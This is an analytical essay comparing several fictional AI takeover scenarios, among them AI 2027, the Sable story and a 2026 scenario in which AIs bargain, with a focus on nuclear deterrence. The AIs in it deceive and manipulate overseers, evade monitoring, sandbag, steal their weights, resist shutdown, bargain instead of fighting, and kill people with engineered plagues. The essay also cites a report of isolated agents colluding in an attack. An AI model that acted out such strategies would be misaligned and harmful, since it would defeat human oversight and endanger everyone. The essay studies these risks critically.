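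After the war, U3 has to rebuild an economy. A commenter on Clymer's post objected that the surviving 3 percent of humanity could not keep the necessary industries going and that the AI would soon stop working. The survivors number about 240 million, but they are starving and scattered across the world, and few would know how to run a chip plant. Clymer has U3's soldiers collect them in trucks and put them to work. By 2029 they are building nuclear power plants, and by 2031 robots outnumber human workers. U3's stored chips would have to last until it could make new ones, and Clymer gives no date for that.

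## The race ending of AI 2027: control of the military, a long wait, then pathogens

Clymer's U3 attacks within months because rival AIs or suspicious engineers might stop it. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI that can wait. It spends more than two years becoming indispensable to the American government, makes a secret deal with its Chinese counterpart, and kills almost everyone only after robots can do people's work. Of the six ways to deal with an arsenal, it mainly uses two: capturing the institutions that command the weapons and waiting out the danger of retaliation. It also disarms the missile submarines, which the story covers in half a sentence near the end.

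The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* presents its scenario as a forecast. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, used to work at OpenAI. He and his co-authors wrote the scenario by repeatedly asking what would happen next. In November 2025 they added a note to the web version explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year for human-level AI, while their median dates were somewhat later.

The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company competing with a fictional Chinese one, DeepCent. OpenBrain's model Agent-4 has learned to value succeeding at research and gaining influence, and it treats the company's rules as an annoyance. In September 2027, researchers find signs that it is working against them. A committee of managers and officials votes 6–4 to keep using it anyway, because DeepCent is only two months behind. Agent-4 then designs its successor, Agent-5, and gives it the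 single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4.

### The coup that Agent-5 puts off

By December 2027 cabinet officials, military leaders and the most powerful members of Congress can talk to Agent-5 directly, and almost all of them do so for hours every day. Officials who refuse lose out to rivals who accept its help. In an appendix, Kokotajlo and colleagues argue that the plot would still work if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist, because many important people already believe it is safe and are also worried about China, jobs and the opposition party.

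Agent-5 could plausibly attempt an open coup at this point, but it holds back because people could probably still "pull the plug". A footnote extends this threat beyond cutting the power to OpenBrain's data centres. According to the footnote, Agent-5 cares much more about reliability than speed, and a risky move might let people stop it for good or delay it for a long time, because they still lead in physical capabilities and "things like access to nuclear weapons".

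This is direct evidence that AI 2027 took nuclear weapons into account in deciding how its AI would behave. It treats the arsenals as one reason for a superhuman AI to be careful in 2027, and lists them as one example among many human advantages. It does not claim that the arsenals would restrain the AI indefinitely.

According to the same footnote, Agent-5 would lose little by waiting, because it wants to expand into space and starting a few years later would forfeit only a tiny part of the resources it could ever reach. Suppose it has a chance *p* of winning now and *q* of winning later, and that the delay reduces what it could gain by a share *s*. It should wait if *q*(1 − *s*) is greater than *p*. If a coup would work 90 percent of the time now and 99 percent of the time in 2030, waiting is better unless the delay reduces the possible gain by more than about 9 percent. A few years' delay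 would reduce it by far less than that, because the gain includes whole galaxies.

However, *q* has to include the chance that someone uncovers the plot or that another AI wins first. These dangers were large and growing for U3, but AI 2027 removes most of them by the end of 2027. Agent-5 largely designed the system that monitors it, it has worked out how to make the next model loyal to itself, and its main rival turns out to be willing to bargain. An AI in a weaker position might have to attack early even if it feared nuclear retaliation, so the scenario's case for patience depends heavily on how well the AI has already hidden itself.

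AI 2027 also says that December 2027 was probably the last month in which people had any plausible chance of keeping control. This seems to conflict with the footnote, since the United States and China still have all their warheads in January 2028. Both can be true if the weapons still work but the people who could order their use no longer would. A president who relies on Agent-5 for advice, as do the generals, is unlikely to decide to bomb its data centres.

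### A warning about a Chinese first strike

In August 2027, before Agent-5 exists, American officials in the story worry that AI might undermine nuclear deterrence. They ask whether a six-month lead in AI could leave an opponent "blind and defenseless", and the president asks whether it is safe to connect AI to the military's command networks. By then the military has tried only older models, for data analysis and surveillance.

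In 2028 Agent-5 uses this fear to get itself deployed. It convinces the US military that China is using DeepCent's AI to build new drones, hypersonic missiles and interceptors, and is preparing an AI-assisted nuclear first strike. It promises to deliver weapons within a few months that could resist all of this. The generals are uncomfortable about taking people out of the loop, but they agree to speed up Agent-5's integration into the armed forces and the arms industry. Chinese AIs make the same case in Beijing.

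Shulman had described governments automating their armies because they distrusted one another. His account probably influenced the similar one in AI 2027, which refers readers to his interview with Patel on a related point, AI managers who direct human workers. AI 2027 adds a nuclear motive for giving the AI an army. A general who thinks an enemy could destroy his missiles in their silos has a strong reason to want faster decisions and better defences, and Agent-5 offers both.

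AI 2027 doesn't specify whether Agent-5 gains any power over a nuclear launch. A footnote describes it in command and control as "by far the best strategist the US has", based on its results in war games, but a strategist may still have to persuade a president. If the generals also let Agent-5 send launch orders, it has seized the American arsenal as well as captured the people in charge. It doesn't need the arsenal, because a president who trusts it already poses little danger to it.

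By 2029 the United States and China both have new interceptors for intercontinental missiles and new missiles that are harder to intercept. Interceptors matter most after a first strike, when the victim has few weapons left. If 40 warheads survive and the attacker's defences stop 90 percent of them, only four arrive. Better missiles raise that number, so the two inventions might roughly cancel out between the United States and China. A country with only its old missiles would have a weaker deterrent than before.

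This period is dangerous for the AIs too, because each country's new weapons could make the other afraid of losing its arsenal, and a nuclear war would destroy the data centres the AIs run on. They can probably manage the danger because they advise both governments. Early in 2028, DeepCent's newest model, DeepCent-2, also recognises that Agent-5 is doing what DeepCent-2 would do in the same position, and the two secretly agree to support each other against people.

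### The treaty and the joint successor

In 2029 the two governments agree to end the arms race. Their AIs propose replacing both systems with a jointly designed one, Consensus-1, and the governments accept, believing it will aim for both America and China to flourish. International monitors watch the United States switch the chips that ran Agent-5 to Consensus-1, and China does the same with its own chips. But the two AIs are misaligned, and Consensus-1 is a compromise between them that inherits their goals.

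AI 2027 explains in an appendix why a deal like this could work between parties that don't trust each other. If one side breaks the agreement when the replacement is 30 percent complete, it has to fight the 30 percent of its own infrastructure that already runs the new AI, Consensus-1, and all of its opponent's infrastructure. Either side could hide a few data centres, but once most of its chips run Consensus-1, its own machines would search for them.

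A commenter on the LessWrong post *AI 2027 Thoughts* doubts that the AIs would bargain. The commenter argues that if the first superintelligence takes everything, a rival can offer only a promise about what it will do if it wins. Replacing the chips gradually partly answers this objection, since neither AI has to rely on a promise once the process is well under way. But it doesn't explain why the stronger AI would start the process when it might win outright. Kokotajlo and colleagues answer that the AIs did not want to have to fight each other, which makes sense for systems that prefer safety to speed. The same discussion also raises the possibility that three to six AI projects might matter instead of two, in which case all of them would have to join the deal.

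The treaty ends the rivalry most likely to lead to a war that would damage the AIs, and it leaves a single AI, Consensus-1, embedded in both militaries. If the Chinese and American nuclear early-warning staffs both rely on Consensus-1, it can keep each government calm about the other and about the AI itself.

### The case for waiting until robots can replace people

An AI would have good reason to wait even if nobody had nuclear weapons. Its computers need electricity, cooling and spare parts, and in 2027 people run the power stations, mines and chip plants that provide them. An AI that killed those people would stop working soon afterwards. Its need for human labour therefore protects humanity and, unlike nuclear retaliation, does not depend on a president's decision. The footnote about nuclear weapons matters because the long wait alone would not show that AI 2027 takes deterrence into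 account.

Consensus-1's predecessors begin removing this protection in 2028. America and China set up special economic zones where AI plans the work and most regulations don't apply. Investors put in trillions of dollars, and people who have lost their jobs elsewhere come for the high wages. Agent-5 uses smartphones and augmented-reality glasses to guide them through every detail of building a factory. Most of the new capacity goes into building more capacity, and by the end of the year the factories produce a million robots a month.

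Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate that the robot economy would double in about a year on its own, and faster while it can buy from the human economy. The world economy now takes about twenty years to double. They say overall growth would speed up by about 1.5 orders of magnitude, or roughly 32 times, which means a doubling time of seven or eight months. They base this on the conversion of car factories to make planes and tanks in the Second World War, but expect superintelligent managers to do it about five times faster.

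AI 2027 supports the one-year figure by comparing a factory's weight with that of its output. Tesla's plant in Shanghai makes about 750,000 cars a year, which weigh around two tons each, or 1.5 million tons in total. The plant itself would weigh about 600,000 tons if it weighed as much per square foot of floor as the Empire State Building, and it probably weighs less because it is not a skyscraper. It therefore makes more than its own weight in cars every year. But a car plant assembles parts and metal from many other factories, and cars are much easier to make than chip-making machines. The comparison shows only that one stage of production can be fast, and the AI needs every stage.

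The story's numbers also leave it uncertain whether there are enough robots by 2030. If production starts at a million a month and doubles every year, the factories will have built about 30 million more by mid-2030, or about 45 million if it doubles every seven or eight months. More than three billion people work today. An economy that serves only an AI could manage with far fewer workers, because robots can work day and night and it would have no use for schools or restaurants and little use for farms. But the robots would still have to run the whole supply chain, from mines to chip plants. A summary on the AI Futures Project's website puts the attack after the AI has a "sufficient number" of robots, but doesn't give a figure.

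*Thoughts on AI 2027*, an essay that Yudkowsky's institute also published in April 2025, argues that the scenario puts too much weight on humanoid robots. Billions of people can already follow instructions well, and a superintelligence building a fully automated economy would probably prefer machines with other shapes. An AI could therefore rule for decades without robots, through human workers like those Agent-5 directs in its factories. It needs robots only if it wants to be able to do without people, as Consensus-1 eventually does because it wants their land.

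The robots also make a nuclear strike less decisive. In December 2027, a few warheads on OpenBrain's data centres might have ended Agent-5's plans. By early 2030, the robot economy fills economic zones around the world and large parts of the ocean, and for about three months it also spreads over prairies and icecaps. The roughly 4,000 warheads that the nuclear states had deployed in 2026 could still do enormous damage to it, but they would be much less likely to destroy every place from which it could rebuild.

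People have little wish to fire their weapons anyway. Most diseases have cures, poverty has ended, and everyone can live on a generous basic income. Leaders stay in office but lead in name only. Everyone knows that people would lose a fight with the AIs, and they trust the AIs more with each week that passes without one. Consensus-1 "waits unusually long (by human standards)" because the power it gains makes its success more certain. It even asks permission to expand into areas where people live, and gets it easily.

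### The attack and the submarines

In mid-2030 Consensus-1 decides that the remaining people are too much of an obstacle. It releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities, lets them infect almost everyone without symptoms, and then triggers them with a chemical spray. Most people die within hours. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, criticised this part of the plot in *My response to AI 2027* (2025).

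A few hours is more than enough time to order a nuclear launch. But a surviving president would first have to understand what was happening and choose targets while relying on networks and advisers that Consensus-1 has had years to control, so his chances look poor. AI 2027 does not describe any government trying to launch, or explain what happens to the missiles in their silos.

Drones then kill the few survivors, such as people in bunkers and "sailors on submarines". In Clymer's story, submarine crews were a reason to start a war. Here, killing them seems to be a minor cleanup task, but another footnote considers how an AI might deal with submarines. It lists undersea drones among the weapons that Agent-5 might offer the US military in 2028. These drones would find and follow enemy nuclear submarines, ready to attack together and prevent a second strike. AI 2027 estimates that perhaps a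 few thousand would be needed.

That footnote describes a disarming strike more specifically than Shulman did. China had six missile submarines in 2026, so a few thousand drones would be hundreds per submarine. That many would make sense if most of them were searching large areas of ocean, or if they were also following submarines that carry no nuclear missiles. It would be cheaper to wait outside a known naval base and follow each submarine as it left.

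A drone would still have to follow a submarine for weeks without running out of power or making enough noise to be detected. The drones would also have to attack at the same time, which is hard to coordinate because radio signals hardly travel through seawater. They could attack at a preset time, but then the attack would be hard to call off or bring forward. Kokotajlo and colleagues don't discuss these problems.

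Other writers disagree about how much AI would help. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), a paper on cooperation and deterrence, warns that AI-based intelligence work could make missiles and submarines much easier to locate. *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence*, a summary of an interview with the two researchers, says AI could combine huge amounts of sensor data to track submarines, but that physics and countermeasures would limit the results.

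Navies would have little time to build better submarines. According to *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025), construction of the first of America's new Columbia-class submarines began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, a year after Consensus-1 attacks. Crews could change their routes and tactics much sooner, or use decoys, but they would be improvising against weapons a superintelligence had designed.

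Capturing governments makes missile submarines easier to find. Consensus-1 has taken over from the AIs that ran the American and Chinese military buildups, so it may know where both navies send their submarines, or be able to suggest where they should go. It might not need to search the ocean for the two countries' missile submarines, which made up 20 of the world's 44 in 2026.

If the drones come for the sailors only after the plague, as the order of the story suggests, the crews have some time to notice that their bases have gone silent. Consensus-1 would be safer sinking the submarines before the spray or at the same moment, using drones that already follow each boat. This may be what AI 2027 means, but its ending treats the sailors as survivors to find afterwards.

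### Russia and the other nuclear states

The other 24 submarines belong to Russia, Britain, France and India. Those four countries, together with Pakistan, Israel and North Korea, held about 56 percent of the world's stockpiled warheads in 2026. None of the seven plays much part in the race ending. Russia tries and fails to steal an OpenBrain model early in 2027, and Russia, India and Israel later join European demands for a pause. While America and China arm themselves, the rest of the world "watches the buildup in horror". Russia hints at "strategic countermeasures" only in the alternative ending, in which the committee votes to slow down.

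Horror might lead Russia's leaders to act. In 2028 they would see America acquiring drones that hunt submarines and interceptors that stop missiles, and China probably doing the same. They would have perhaps a year before both systems worked well enough to threaten the Russian arsenal. They could put more missiles on alert, threaten to attack the new factories, or demand a place in the treaty. Russia has no AI comparable to Agent-5, so the secret deal between the AIs gives nobody direct influence over Russia's decisions.

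*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the think tank IAPS, is mainly about a contest between America and China. It argues that neutralising nuclear weapons before rivals notice and intervene would be very difficult, possibly even for an early superintelligence. For example, governments can keep their command systems off outside networks, which makes cyberattacks harder. In AI 2027 the buildup is public and takes at least a year, so Russia would have plenty of time to notice.

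*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an online essay, supports *AI 2027*'s decision to give these countries so little attention. It argues that nuclear weapons only give a state time to strengthen its second-strike forces. A state without comparable AI cannot do so fast enough, and it eventually loses its power even though it still has its missiles. Consensus-1 might also win over the remaining governments as its predecessors won over Washington. By late 2029 there are economic zones all around the world, and *AI 2027* describes a "total capture of government and media". This could explain why Russia does nothing in 2030, but not why it does nothing in 2028, when it still has time to act and its government has not yet had years of help from a superintelligence.

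Kokotajlo and colleagues researched other parts of the scenario much more thoroughly. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Scott Alexander lists supplements on computing power, timelines, the speed of AI progress, AI goals and security. He says they turn the scenario from a "cool story" into a contribution backed by research. None of the five is about nuclear forces, so no published calculation supports the estimate of a few thousand drones.

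## The Sable story in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies

Consensus-1, the last AI in AI 2027, waits for its robots while the world enjoys peace and growing wealth. Sable, the AI in a story that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published in September 2025, uses a disease to speed up the same process. People fall ill and need AI to treat them, so they hand over computers and jobs to Sable, which secretly caused the disease.

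The Sable story is the middle part of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares that calls for a worldwide halt to developing superhuman AI. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Soares is president. Of the six ways to deal with an arsenal, Sable, the story's AI, mainly uses outwaiting. It attacks humanity while its own computers are still easy to destroy, but nobody recognises the attack, so no government knows there is an enemy to threaten.

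### From a test run to a hidden cluster

In the story, a company called Galvanic has just trained an AI called Sable. SuperSummary's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a study guide to the book, lists three differences from earlier AIs: Sable has a long-term memory like a person's, performs better the more machines it runs on, and reasons in numbers instead of words. Galvanic runs it overnight on 200,000 GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, and asks it to solve hard mathematical problems. Sable puts some of its effort into the mathematics and the rest into improving how it thinks. Within an hour, its thoughts are in a form so unfamiliar that Galvanic's monitoring systems can no longer reliably detect a plan to escape.

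Sable expects Galvanic to train it further the next morning by strengthening whatever thinking produced the right answers. It repeats certain thoughts as it works so that this training will build them into every later version. It also avoids proving the Riemann Hypothesis, the most famous unsolved problem in the set, because that would attract too much attention.

A few days later Galvanic releases Sable to corporate customers. Copies on the customers' networks start to coordinate and steal the file of numbers that defines the model. Sable then obtains about 2,000 GPUs through some mixture of theft, fraud, blackmail and diverted server time. This is a hundredth of what it had on the first night, but nobody is monitoring these GPUs, and the copy running on them directs all the others.

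Sable wants to make itself smarter, but more training might change its goals, a problem Galvanic also faces. It settles for replacing Sable-mini, a smaller model that Galvanic is about to release to the public, with its own version. Over the next two months, copies of Sable-mini befriend lonely people, run scams and take remote jobs, using generated video to get through the interviews. They influence lobbyists and supply criminal groups with software. A human helper sets up advanced robots in a remote barn, and Sable uses bribes and funding to get access to biological laboratories.

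### A disease that creates demand for AI

Three months later, Sable is most worried about other AIs. It spoils competitors' training runs, stirs up scandals and introduces small flaws into chips, but it cannot reach some military AI laboratories because their networks have no outside connection. These laboratories are the only part of any armed forces in SuperSummary's account of the plot, and Sable worries about them because they might build a rival, not because of any weapons they guard.

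Killing everyone would remove the rivals, but Sable, like Agent-5, still needs people to maintain its data centres. It is far from being what Ajeya Cotra, in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, calls "self-sufficient AI", meaning systems that can do without human labour. Sable wants to weaken people's control over AI while keeping the power stations and chip plants running, so it decides that the best weapon is one that lets it choose whom to save.

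Sable designs a virus that spreads as a mild cold and causes several kinds of cancer about a month later. The outbreak starts at an institute in San Francisco, where the police arrest a researcher. He says he was trying to make a beneficial virus and his AI had suggested it, but in the logs, the AI repeatedly warns him against the plan. The logs may be false, but the investigators apparently believe them.

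Existing cancer drugs are in short supply and do not treat every type. Sable-mini can propose a cure for an individual patient after studying their genome for an hour, so people devote every GPU in the world to running it. If each patient needed one GPU for that hour, a cluster the size of Galvanic's could handle 4.8 million people a day and would take nearly five years to cover the world's population. Every additional data centre would save lives, and people would die if chips were used to train rival AIs instead. The plague therefore stops the training of Sable's competitors, which sabotage could not do, even in countries whose networks Sable has never entered.

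Six months after the outbreak, a tenth of humanity is dead, or more than 800 million people. Unusually many AI researchers have died because many of them attended a conference in San Francisco as the virus began to spread. Employers are so short of workers that resistance to automation disappears. A year later the cancers come back, and factories start building humanoid robots to replace the dead workers. The robots and the shrinking human population run the world together until, three years after leaving Galvanic, Sable understands its own workings well enough to improve itself without changing its goals. It then rapidly becomes a superintelligence.

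In about a week, Sable develops molecular machinery far better than anything people have. It soon has tiny factories that copy themselves, perhaps as often as once an hour. At that rate, one kilogram of machinery would become about 17,000 tonnes in a day. Sable may then kill the remaining people deliberately, or they may die because its power plants heat the Earth until the oceans boil.

### Why nobody can threaten Sable

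For most of those three years the nuclear arsenals would still work. The disease kills slowly and doctors can treat it, so presidents, missile crews and communications would mostly survive the first wave. Governments stay armed and are grateful for the help. Clymer's plague, by contrast, destroys governments within weeks but leaves the submarines as a problem.

A government can carry out a deterrent threat only if it notices the forbidden act, works out who was responsible (which strategists call attribution) and can reach something the culprit values. Sable prevents the first two. The outbreak looks like an accident, so officials search for a cure instead of an enemy, and the man they arrest has no army or country to retaliate against.

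The size of the arsenal hardly matters if governments are unlikely to identify Sable in time. Suppose they have one chance in a thousand. Even if they would certainly fire once they knew, Sable's expected loss is a thousandth of what their weapons could destroy. Better investigators might change Sable's plans completely, while doubling the number of submarines would do little.

A state can also threaten in advance to destroy whoever releases a plague, and Russia's published conditions for nuclear use come close to this. Such a threat could still worry an AI that expected to be found out, and would give it another reason to hide. But Sable has to hide anyway, because people could switch off its computers or retrain it without using weapons. Its secrecy is therefore poor evidence that Yudkowsky and Soares were thinking about nuclear deterrence.

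Dependence on AI would protect Sable even if the truth came out in the second year. A president who ordered strikes on the data centres would destroy the machines keeping his own citizens alive, and he would have to strike them in every country at once. Shulman's AI holds governments off by threatening to release a disease. Sable has already released a disease and is treating the victims, which gives it much the same protection without a threat.

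The greater nuclear danger to Sable is that a government might wrongly blame a rival for the virus, which comes out of an American laboratory and kills people all over the world. Leaders in Moscow or Beijing might not believe that one careless researcher was responsible, and a war between the nuclear powers would wreck the infrastructure that Sable chose a slow disease to preserve. Sable could use Sable-mini to calm people down, but SuperSummary reports neither such a dispute nor any attempt to prevent one.

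### What Yudkowsky and Soares say about states

Neither SuperSummary's chapter-by-chapter account nor either of the two reviews discussed below mentions nuclear weapons in the Sable story. A summary could easily omit a passing remark about them, but probably not a step in which Sable dealt with the arsenals.

The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* answers eight questions about the story, including why Galvanic is fairly careful and why only one AI is as smart as Sable, but none about why governments or armies do not respond. The answer to "Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?" mentions an atomic bomb, but only as an example of a technology that took the world by surprise.

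The closest thing to an explanation is in another part of the website, *Can we just pull the plug?*, where Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a smart AI would hide its plans "until it's too late to respond". By the time its operators noticed an escape, it could be running on stolen computers or in a rogue state's data centre. This would explain why nobody retaliates, although the passage is about switching off computers and does not mention weapons. If the rogue state had nuclear weapons, they would protect the AI, since anyone who bombed the data centre would risk a nuclear war. The Sable story doesn't use this possibility.

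Yudkowsky and Soares do consider that risk in the last part of the book, where they repeat Yudkowsky's 2023 proposal for air strikes on illegal data centres. They have little faith in any defence once a superintelligence exists. In *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?* they discuss stricter rules for biological laboratories and better computer security, and conclude that a superintelligence would find another way, perhaps by founding a religion or buying robots.

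That argument fits the end of the story better than the middle. While the plague spreads, Sable is not yet a superintelligence and still depends on chips in buildings that people own. The book compares a war against superhuman AI to an 1825 cavalry regiment meeting a modern army, but during those years Sable has no such advantage and is safe only as long as nobody looks for it.

### The 80,000 Hours retelling

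In March 2026, *New Video* (Messinger and Floyd) announced AI in Context's film of the Sable story. AI in Context is the YouTube channel of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. The film-makers listed their changes in *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They made most of the changes either to fit the story and the book's main arguments into 40 minutes or to make Sable resemble present-day AI. Their Sable reasons in ordinary text, runs as many separate copies and retrains itself directly. They wanted to show that a takeover might not need any major breakthrough in how AI works.

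None of the listed changes concerns how governments respond, and the film-makers do not say that they considered a different weapon. They give the pandemic's several waves as an example of the plot points they simplified or dropped. In the book, the waves matter because returning cancers keep people dependent until the robots are ready. If doctors could cure everyone once, people could take back the chips and start asking how the virus came about.

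The film's reading list, on 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?*, has a section on how realistic the story is, covering seven topics that include self-improvement, biological risk and AIs that resist shutdown. None is about armed forces or intelligence agencies, so the film-makers seem to have checked whether an AI could behave like Sable but not whether states would behave as they do in the story.

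### Would nobody notice?

In the story, intelligence agencies blame Sable's cyberattacks on human hackers, and nobody suspects an AI during a plague that lasts for years. Kraus (2025), who reviewed the book for Lawfare in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, finds this unrealistic today and even less plausible in a world where AI can solve the hardest problems in mathematics. He also suggests that cheap AI monitors could check the messages and memories of more powerful systems for signs of a plot.

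His objection concerns the part of the story that keeps the nuclear arsenals out of it. The arrested researcher tells people that an AI gave him the idea, a clue a competent investigator would follow. Suspicion would not be enough for a nuclear launch, and it might come after everyone depended on Sable-mini for treatment. But in the five months before the outbreak, Sable's hidden copy has only about 2,000 GPUs, and a government that found them could cut the power or send in the police.

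Scott Alexander, who helped write AI 2027, argues in his Astral Codex Ten review that the parallel scaling that makes Sable so clever overnight is a convenient invention that lets one AI turn dangerous before anyone can study it. He also finds the hacking and the bioweapon needlessly dramatic. He thinks people will hand the economy to AI because it is profitable, as they do in AI 2027, and that Yudkowsky and Soares added the drama to answer critics from 2005 who thought nobody would be so foolish. If he is right, Sable's disease is there partly to persuade readers that people would give up control.

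In *Resources for Part II*, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the scenario is not a prediction and that many paths lead to the same end. Asked *Why did you pick this setup?*, they answer, "Because it's plausible and easy to write." They are explaining the near-future setting, since a later date would have forced them to invent more technology. They do not say why they chose a disease. They add that Sable has many options and that the story follows one arbitrarily.

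This is the lower-bound argument again, and it works well against doubts about a particular hack or virus. It works less well against Kraus's objection, because every slow route needs people to overlook the AI for months or years. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that they made the story slow as a concession to readers. They say they chose an especially slow scenario, and that Galvanic could have told Sable to improve itself, which would have taken the story from the first night directly to the superintelligence of the last chapter. Governments would then have had almost no time to notice. Alexander disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares about whether an AI could improve that quickly.

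## A 2026 scenario in which the AIs bargain instead of attacking

Sable wins partly because it keeps every other AI weaker than itself. In AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), two misaligned AIs face a rival that is loyal to the United States, runs on far more chips, and is overtaking them. They try to push the great powers into a war. When the United States declines to fight, they offer to leave Earth alone in exchange for three quarters of space, and they never try to disarm anyone.

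Steven Veld wrote the scenario as part of MATS, a research training programme, and published it on 11 January 2026. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project helped him choose the events and broadly agree that they are at least plausible. Veld started from AI 2027 and made two main changes. In his version, three American companies are within a month of each other, and Agent-4 resists when people decide to shut it down. In AI 2027's alternative ending, Agent-4 gives up without resisting, which Kokotajlo now calls a flaw. Veld also made AI slightly easier to align and the US government somewhat more competent.

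Veld kept AI 2027's dates so as not to change too much at once. Those dates are early even by the AI 2027 team's own forecasts. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo (2026) gave mid-2028 as his median date for when an AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than its AI ones. Veld thinks much of the story would unfold similarly in 2030 or 2035.

### How Agent-4 finds protectors

By September 2027, OpenBrain's Agent-4 is far better than top human experts at hacking and biology, and its developers are collecting evidence against it. It could copy itself out of the company, but it would then have few chips and no powerful allies. Instead, it lets Chinese hackers, who have already stolen an earlier model, steal a copy of it. DeepCent, the Chinese company, gives the copy to its own AI to study. That AI is also misaligned, and the two agree to work together. They have no reason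 to cheat each other, because neither can take power alone.

In October a whistleblower leaks a memo about Agent-4. The president has Agent-4 and Elara-3, the model of a competing company, Elaris Labs, test each other for hidden goals. Elara-3 is trustworthy, but Agent-4 has removed the worst evidence from its own records, and human scientists find the results ambiguous. The White House orders Agent-4's shutdown anyway. China freezes its copies as well, but by then Agent-4 has placed others in data centres around the world.

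In November Agent-4 makes itself available for anyone to download and writes to the leaders of several dozen countries. It claims that the Americans shut it down for refusing to serve their domination of the world. It also argues, more convincingly, that the United States has more computing power for AI training than everyone else combined and will soon leave them behind. The US government threatens sanctions against any country that runs Agent-4 and offers chips to those that accept inspections. America's closest allies, including Britain, France and Israel, side with it. More than a dozen countries, including Russia, India and Pakistan, refuse and cautiously start using Agent-4.

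These three countries and China held about 5,380 of the world's 9,745 stockpiled warheads in 2026, or 55 percent. Those weapons protect the AIs, though Veld does not point this out. A president who wanted to destroy every data centre running Agent-4 would have to bomb Russia. Agent-4 shelters in several nuclear states, and disarming them would only weaken its protection. The Sable story does not use this possibility of sheltering in nuclear states.

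### Access to weapons, but not to nuclear command

As tension rises, many governments put Agent-4 in charge of choosing targets for drone swarms and cruise missiles. In countries that keep it out, it gains hidden access to military software. DeepCent's improved model, Deep-2, controls a substantial part of China's military technology. Agent-4 also works with a few terrorist groups that have begun making viruses.

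A footnote adds that neither AI "has been able to compromise any nation's nuclear command systems". The AIs have therefore seized conventional weapons but failed to seize nuclear ones, a limit that none of the earlier stories states so plainly. This is good evidence that Veld had nuclear forces in mind, but he doesn't explain the failure. The IAPS paper on deterrence offers the reason that governments can keep their nuclear command systems off outside networks. But governments could do the same for some of their drones and missiles, and the story doesn't make clear why superhuman hackers get into one kind of system and not the other.

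Some evidence from 2026 makes the hidden access more believable. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report for the AI testing organisation METR, found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated with each other, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a 32-step attack on a corporate network simulated by the UK government's AI Security Institute, succeeding in three of ten attempts. But according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*, the institute claimed only that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems once someone had gained access to the network. Neither case involved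 nuclear command systems, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face seem mainly to have been trying to find out how a test was scoring them.

### A 10 percent chance of winning

Even with these weapons, the AIs put their chance of a successful takeover at only 10 percent, and much of that chance depends on turning people against each other.

Waiting could improve Agent-5's odds in AI 2027, but here it would reduce the odds for Agent-4 and Deep-2. Elaris now has most of OpenBrain's chips, and more than 300,000 automated researchers are improving Elara-3 around the clock. Within months, Elara-3 would be far more capable than either of them. They decide to act while they still have an advantage, knowing that the weapons they have gathered might at least get them a settlement.

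Suppose the AIs could win 40 percent of the time after a great-power war and 2.5 percent of the time without one, and they put the chance of such a war at one in five. Their overall chance of winning is then 10 percent (0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 2.5). If the chance of war falls to one in twenty, their chance of winning drops to about 4 percent, even though they have lost no weapons. These numbers are invented, since Veld gives only the total, but they illustrate how much a government can achieve by refusing to escalate.

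### The war that does not spread

On 4 December 2027 an Iranian drone swarm strikes an Elaris data centre in the United Arab Emirates. Iran is one of the countries using Agent-4, though Veld does not specify whether Agent-4 suggested the attack or guided the drones. Iran's government calls it self-defence against an American superintelligence and promises more attacks until the United States stops its AI research. Russia and China then warn that further AI progress could justify a nuclear response, which would go beyond Russia's published conditions for using nuclear weapons.

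The United States destroys much of Iran's drone infrastructure and goes no further. Agent-4 and Deep-2 conclude that they probably cannot push the conflict far enough to "cripple society's defenses against an AI takeover", so they change their plan.

The failure matters because the AIs were relying mainly on the war. They wanted governments to use their forces on each other, so that nobody would be able to deal with what the AIs did next. They had no plan to find submarines or destroy silos, and an armed and frightened Russia was more useful to them than a disarmed one. Of the six ways of dealing with an arsenal, this is provoking, with some capture because Deep-2 already has great influence in the Chinese Communist Party.

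The quarrel in Veld's story is harder to defuse than the one in Clymer's, which rests on a deception. In Veld's story, the other countries have real grounds for fearing American superintelligence, and a private call between leaders would only confirm that the United States was building it. But American leaders know that hostile AIs are encouraging the conflict, which gives them a good reason not to be drawn in.

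Veld leaves open whether the AIs wanted a nuclear war or a large conventional one. They may have wanted different things. A nuclear exchange would probably destroy the Chinese data centres that Deep-2 depends on, while Agent-4 has copies in many countries and might expect some to survive.

### Fear of retaliation

American leaders are at first tempted to ignore the nuclear threats, until Elara-3 persuades them not to. It grants that ignoring such threats might normally be rational, because a government that used nuclear weapons to stop another country's research would expect nuclear retaliation. But Elara-3 argues that Agent-4 and Deep-2 are behind much of what is happening, and that they lack people's fear of retaliation.

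A footnote gives two reasons for this. First, the AIs have little to lose, since staying alive will not help them for long if the United States overtakes them and makes them irrelevant. The leaders of Russia or China might face a similar decline, but they see it less clearly because they fear immediate destruction, and they can hope for a place in a world led by the United States. Second, the AIs are more sensitive than most people to the size of the prize, and they value control of whole galaxies so much that they will risk annihilation for it.

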